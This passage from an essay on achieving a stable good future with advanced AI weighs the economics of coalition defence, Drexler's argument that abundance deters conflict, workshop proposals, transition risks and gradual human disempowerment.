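That depends heavily on how much defence it takes to stop an attack. Suppose the coalition holds 90% of the world's resources and an enemy spends the other 10% on attack. If one unit of defence stops three units of attack, the coalition has to spend less than 4% of its resources on defence. If it takes five units of defence to stop one unit of attack, the coalition has to spend 56%. If it takes more than nine, the coalition loses even if it spends everything. At 56%, the coalition survives but grows more slowly and has much less left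 for the things that make it worth joining. In all of these cases, a member that could defeat all the others would have no reason to stay.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, argues that abundance could give rivals less reason to attack each other. He thinks of AI as a resource that people can direct, not a single being with plans of its own, and expects it to greatly expand what people can design and build. If total wealth could grow a thousandfold, two rivals would gain far more by securing that growth than by fighting over their shares of it.

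Drexler's argument depends on how much rivals value additional wealth. He explicitly assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's wealth. One can cooperate and keep its half, or try for dominance. If it tries and wins, it gets 90% of the world's wealth. If it loses, it keeps a tenth of what it has today. If total wealth stays the same, the gamble is worthwhile when the chance of winning exceeds 80%. If cooperation or victory also multiplies total wealth by a thousand, the chance has to exceed 94%. Drexler thinks nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because each side is unsure what the other has secretly developed and how a conflict between AI systems would go. Few governments could therefore claim odds this high.

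By contrast, a country that values every unit of wealth equally would gamble if its chance of winning exceeded 53% without the growth or 56% with it, so abundance would hardly change its decision. Locusts have preferences of this kind, and so do people who mainly want to be richer than everyone else, since no amount of growth lets both sides come first. For growth to discourage gambling, rulers also have to believe in it before it happens. If they give the thousandfold increase only a 10% chance, the threshold in the logarithmic case is about 84%, barely higher than with no growth.

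Drexler thinks countries would need more than abundance, because a rich neighbour may still be dangerous. They would also need defences that work and a way to check that others are not preparing to attack. He hopes that AI will let countries build defensive systems very quickly, and that they can agree to reveal particular facts about their forces while keeping other secrets. But industry that can produce defences quickly can probably produce weapons quickly too, so inspectors would have to look at factories as well as armies.

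All these arrangements work best for people who can leave, pay, fight or threaten. At the July workshop, Richard Ngo assumed that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, and he wanted the relationship between the strong and the weak to resemble the one between parent and child. Parents look after children who cannot pay them or defend themselves, so a society built on such care could treat people well without needing them. According to Schaeffer, when someone asked how to create that love and care, Ngo said there was lots of work to do.

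At the same workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that future models learn from them. This is cheap and might help, so it is worth trying. But if caring AI systems grow more slowly than uncaring ones, they may still need a bargain, a coalition or an enforced limit to survive.

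### Destinations, processes and the years between

Some proposals for a good future specify a destination, such as a permanent division of space between humans and AI systems. Others specify a process, such as free exit or bargaining, and leave the result open. A process leaves room to correct moral mistakes, as a viatopia is meant to, but it needs protection. A rule that nobody may impose their values on others has to be very hard to repeal, so even a process built on that rule requires settling one feature of the end state in advance.

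Most of these pictures, of either kind, describe a society in which trustworthy agents already negotiate for everyone or defences already work, and leave out the transition to it. During that transition, AI systems would be powerful enough to give someone a decisive advantage before the agents and defences were ready. Anyone who expected a permanent settlement would also want to grab as much as possible before it took effect. In the growth example, a rival that seized another 9% of all resources at the start would cut its wait from about 960 years to about 460.

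Drexler comes closer than most to dealing with the transition. He wants planners to work backwards from good outcomes, as in backcasting, and thinks they can start before their leaders agree. Military analysts could study defensive strategies and methods of inspection while official policy remained competitive, and have the results ready when that policy began to fail. Milton Friedman gave similar advice about preparing for crises. Analysts could start this work this year, but Drexler's proposal includes no reason to think the competitive policy will begin to fail before one side has won.

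### What to do if nobody finds one

The failure of a few workshops to find a stable good society is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone is 70% confident that one exists, and thinks each workshop has a 10% chance of finding it if it does. After two failures, their confidence should fall only to about 65%. If each workshop had a 60% chance, it should fall to about 27%. The search so far looks more like the first case, because the meetings have lasted only a day or two each and few people work on the question full time.

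It can still be a good reason for delay. Someone about to make an irreversible change should want to know that it can lead to at least one acceptable state, and 65% is poor odds for the whole of humanity. Delay also prolongs the period in which economies and armies depend on people, who can therefore demand something in return for their cooperation. But it doesn't remove the competition that MacInnes describes. If only one country slows down, its rivals may overtake it, and its citizens may have less influence over the result.

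Planners can change direction without knowing the whole answer if they know which feature makes good states unstable. Patell's argument is a reason to work on detection and on limits to surprise attack. The calculation about the coalition is a reason to spend on defence before more capable AI. At the July workshop, Beatrice Erkers of the organisation Existential Hope presented two scenarios with broader changes. In one, countries coordinate to limit AI systems that act on their own, and they develop tools instead. In the other, technology development is decentralised among many groups, so no single group controls it. Tools would keep people involved in more decisions, but Carlsmith expects that keeping human labour important in the long run would require massive restrictions on competition. He doubts that this is the right path.

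Planning without any idea of a stable end state is most dangerous if *Gradual Disempowerment* is right. Piecemeal reformers need to notice when things get worse and be able to do something about it. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, each step can look like an improvement, since the software is cheaper than the team it replaced and the services may be better. The harm is that people lose the power to object, and they may not notice until they try to use it.

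Reformers could address part of this by measuring that power. They could track how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, or how many soldiers would have to obey for a coup to succeed. If those numbers fell, reformers could insist on new protections before allowing more automation. A legislature might give every citizen shares in AI companies, for example, or require human consent for certain uses of force. People could do this without describing the final society, but they would have to act while strikes are still effective, which in some industries may be only a few more years.
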